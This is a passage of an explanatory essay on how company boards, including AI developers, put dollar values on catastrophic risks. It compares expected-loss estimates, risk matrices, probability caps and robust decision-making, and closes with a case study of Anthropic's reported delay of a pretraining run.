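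Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tried to reproduce the effect with surveys. Fines deterred respondents, with little sign that they weakened social motives, and had no effect after they were removed. The researchers caution that a survey is not a field experiment, so the original result may still be right for the parents in Haifa.

The study has limited bearing on a board's risk estimate, because estimating a loss doesn't give the company permission to cause it. It applies better to penalties, such as California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer might regard that penalty as a fee for skipping a safety requirement, particularly if its managers had previously felt bound to comply.

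In a 2000 study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying $1 million for a five-year-old's liver transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child. When he instead had to choose which of two children to save, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

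A board that bought a safeguard after months of cost-benefit analysis might therefore get less credit than one that bought it at once. Tetlock's experiment suggests why a director might hesitate to ask, in a minuted meeting, what dollar value to put on a death. It doesn't show that deliberating about money leads to bad choices, because the participants were judging somebody else's decision.

Low probabilities also distort decisions. In a 1993 laboratory experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, people bid for insurance against losing $4 or $40. When a loss was fairly likely, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At a 1% chance, the bids split into two groups, with some people offering nothing and others offering far more than the expected loss. A board with the same split would have some directors who ignored the catastrophe and others who would pay far more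 than the expected loss to insure against it.

Later evidence complicates the idea that people neglect unlikely losses. Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout reported in 2009 that participants bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss and the insurer's markup were held constant. If people underinsure against disasters outside the laboratory, low probability alone may not be the reason.

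Both experiments used chances far above the 0.01% in the three-event example. In 2001, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman tested smaller ones by describing a chemical plant whose yearly chance of a deadly accident was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. People who saw only one of these numbers rated the plant about equally risky, whichever number they saw. People could tell the probabilities apart only when given detailed comparisons, such as descriptions of car accidents and their likelihood.

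This is an argument for dollar figures as much as against them. For a trillion-dollar loss, those three probabilities give expected annual losses of $10 million, $1 million and $100,000. A director can easily see the difference between $10 million and $100,000, even if one in 100,000 and one in 10 million feel the same. The dollar figures are still no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate them.

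Executives may share some of the public's habits. In a 1987 review of interviews and surveys, James March and Zur Shapira concluded that managers tended to ignore very unlikely events, whatever their consequences, and had little wish to reduce risk to one number. Professional insurers do price such events, and the underwriters in the experiments described earlier charged extra when the probability was unclear. Nobody seems to have run comparable experiments on the directors of AI companies, so for now the safest inference from this research is about how outsiders will judge a board.

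### What happens when the entry is blank

GM also provides an example of a decision made without a dollar value for lives. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position, cutting the power and disabling the airbags. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, and it did not recall the cars until 2014. Viscusi notes that none of the cost assessments made public estimated how many people would die or put a value on their lives. Those assessments therefore gave a precise cost for the recall but no figure for the deaths, and a missing figure is easy to treat as zero.

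GM later attributed 13 deaths to the switch. The transport department valued a life at $9.1 million at the time, so preventing those deaths would have been worth $118 million, slightly more than the cost of the recall. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which raises the value to $455 million. GM could not have known either death count in 2007, as Viscusi accepts, but to make even a rough estimate, someone would have had to ask how many deaths to expect.

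AI developers face the same imbalance. Their budgets show the cost of a safeguard and the revenue lost to a delay in exact dollars, while the harm avoided may be described only in words.

Dollar figures also let a board compare safeguards that do different things. Of the two $5 million safeguards in the first section, one cuts the chance of the billion-dollar event from 1% to 0.4%, and the other halves the chance of the trillion-dollar event. The second reduces the public's expected loss by $50 million a year and the first by only $6 million, although the first sounds slightly more effective.

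Dollar figures also expose assumptions. Viscusi could show that Ford and GM undervalued lives because both had put the value of a life in writing, at $200,000. If they had recorded only that the risk was "acceptable", he would have had no figure to correct. Critics of dollar figures often use the Pinto analysis as their main example, but that analysis is also how they know what was wrong with Ford's reasoning. This benefit depends on outsiders seeing the figure, and a company with a bad number has strong reason to keep it private.

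### Risk matrices

Many companies avoid dollar figures by using a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity with colors or scores that show which risks need attention first. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that such a grid can rank risks worse than chance would.

A version of his argument needs only a grid of four squares. Suppose losses go up to $1 billion, and the grid splits losses at $500 million and likelihood at 50%. A risk that is high on both is red, one that is high on only one is yellow, and one that is low on both is green. Suppose also that larger losses are less likely, so that the probability is 75% minus one percentage point for every $10 million of loss.

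A $100 million loss then has a 65% chance, which makes it yellow, with an expected loss of $65 million. A $375 million loss has a 37.5% chance, which makes it green, with an expected loss of about $141 million. All the yellow risks have expected losses below $125 million, and all the green ones have expected losses above it. Someone who relied on the colors to pick the larger of a yellow and a green risk would therefore always be wrong, and would do better by tossing a coin.

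The proof doesn't show that every matrix is this bad. The reversal depends on large losses being less likely than small ones, but that is the normal pattern for catastrophes.

The three-event example shows how a more typical matrix could mislead a board. Suppose the likelihood rating is 1 for chances below 0.1%, 2 from 0.1%, 3 from 1%, 4 from 10% and 5 from 50%. The severity rating is 1 for losses below $1 million, 2 from $1 million, 3 from $100 million, 4 from $1 billion and 5 from $10 billion. The score is the product of the two ratings.

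| Event | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly error | 4 | 2 | 8 | $1 million |
| Large incident | 3 | 4 | 12 | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 5 | 5 | $100 million |

The catastrophe ranks last in the matrix, although it accounts for 90% of the expected loss. Its score would still be 5 if it cost $10 trillion or were nine times more likely. The $5 million safeguard that halves its probability also leaves the score at 5, while the other $5 million safeguard lowers the large incident's score from 12 to 8. A board that followed the matrix would therefore buy the second safeguard, even though it is less valuable.

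A better scale would go up one point for every tenfold increase in likelihood or loss, and the board would add the two ratings. The catastrophe is 100 times less likely than the large incident but 1,000 times more costly, so it would score one point higher. Because each point represents a factor of ten, adding the ratings is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by loss, and the repaired matrix is therefore a dollar estimate rounded to the nearest power of ten.

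Defenders of the matrix can point out that a committee will agree on a rating sooner than on a number. Kahneman and colleagues found that people's ratings of outrage and punishment were much more consistent than their dollar awards, which supports this argument. But a committee could agree on every rating in the table and still rank the catastrophe last.

### Four other ways to decide

The simplest option for a board that distrusts the $111 million figure is to ask for a range. If the catastrophe's yearly chance could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%, the expected annual loss is between $21 million and about $1 billion. The $5 million safeguard that halves the chance is worth between $5 million and $500 million to the public, so the board can buy it without knowing the probability more precisely. The $30 million safeguard that eliminates the event is worth between $10 million and $1 billion,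 so the board would have to decide whether it believes the chance is above 0.003%, the break-even point.

Giving a range resolves the complaint about hidden uncertainty, at least if the experts who supply it are candid, but not the complaints about measuring harm in dollars or about whose losses the company counts.

#### A cap on the probability

Nuclear and aviation regulators often limit how likely a disaster may be. In the United States, the nuclear regulator's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. A failure that would probably destroy a large airliner should have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour.

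Suppose a regulator capped the chance of the trillion-dollar event at one in 100,000 a year for each developer. The developer in the example has a chance ten times the cap. Halving it would not be enough, so the board would have to buy the $30 million safeguard or stop operating the system. If the cap were one in 10,000, the developer would already comply and the board would not have to buy any safeguard.

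The rule doesn't require putting a dollar value on a death, and it applies equally to a start-up and a trillion-dollar company, so it avoids the complaints about the unit and the wrong party. But it ignores cost, so a board would have to buy the safeguard even if it cost $10 billion a year.

Showing compliance with a risk limit is harder than setting one. Aircraft engineers can calculate a one-in-a-billion chance partly from the tested failure rates of individual parts, but AI developers have no equivalent records. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended using risk limits for frontier AI mainly to help set limits on what models can do. They thought risk estimates were not yet reliable enough to be the basis for deciding whether to release a model.

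#### Robust decision-making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably well in most. A common measure is regret, the difference between an option's cost and the cost of the best option in the same future. The table gives each option's yearly cost to the public, including the remaining expected loss from the catastrophe.

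| Yearly chance of catastrophe | No safeguard | Halve it for $5 million | Eliminate it for $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $55 million | $30 million |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $505 million | $30 million |
| **Largest regret** | **$970 million** | **$475 million** | **$20 million** |

A board that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would buy the $30 million safeguard. At worst, it would have wasted $20 million a year. It would have to decide which of the three probabilities to include, but would not need to say which one it believed. If it thought no probability above 0.005% was plausible, the $5 million safeguard would be the better choice.

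Robust decision-making is just as vulnerable as the expected loss to counting the wrong party's harm. If the board counts only the $50 billion that its shareholders could lose, the largest regret is $20 million with no safeguard, about $5 million with the cheaper safeguard and about $30 million with the safeguard that eliminates the catastrophe, so the option that was best for the public now ranks worst.

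#### Separate totals for deaths and damage

A board could also count deaths and dollars separately. Suppose the billion-dollar incident causes 20 deaths and $800 million of damage, and the catastrophe causes 50,000 deaths and $500 billion of damage. Valuing each life at $10 million gives the same total losses as before. Counted separately, the expected harm is 5.2 deaths and $59 million of damage a year.

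The $30 million safeguard prevents five expected deaths and $50 million of expected damage. It pays for itself on damage alone, so the board can approve it without valuing a life. The $5 million safeguard against the large incident prevents $4.8 million of expected damage and 0.12 expected deaths a year, so the board has to decide whether preventing those deaths is worth the remaining $200,000. Declining would imply that a life is worth less than about $1.7 million, well below the $14.2 million that the transport department uses.

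When deaths and financial losses are reported as separate totals, readers still have to weigh lives against money, but only for decisions that depend on that trade-off. Readers who reject the official value of a life can also apply their own. Separate totals therefore seem better than a single dollar total for any event that might kill people.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a decision of this kind. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January, according to a paragraph of his essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to navigate safely.

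Anthropic delayed the model mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

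The stated reasons for the delay hardly mention money. The paragraph announcing it gives no probability of harm and no dollar amount for the harm avoided or the delay itself. It describes the sacrifice in terms of time, calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded it, describes the company as trying to put "prudence over profit". In both essays, Amodei discusses money as something the company gives up and does not use it to measure the risk.

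The decision most resembles a cap, because Anthropic set a standard and waited until it could meet it. But the announcement doesn't quantify the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the company was in November or what would satisfy it in January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might simply fall between two training runs. Rojas reports that smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects this to recover some of the lost time but far from all of it.

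Investors put a price on the news, but it is hard to interpret. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which would be $70 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have moved the price. The company could also afford to wait. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that it had just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record.

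With a dollar estimate, Anthropic's board could have worked out how much the delay needed to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the six-week delay cost the company $6 billion. For the public, it would break even if it cut the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.6 percentage points. If the danger were extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, a cut of one in 13 million would be enough. The board would see that its answer depended on which of these outcomes the extra security and alignment work made less likely.

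Anthropic would also have to consider competitors. If the delay cut its chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one percentage point, the delay would be worth $10 billion to the public. If the delay also let a less careful developer take the lead, and that raised the chance of the same catastrophe by half a point, the net benefit would be $5 billion, which is less than the cost of the delay.
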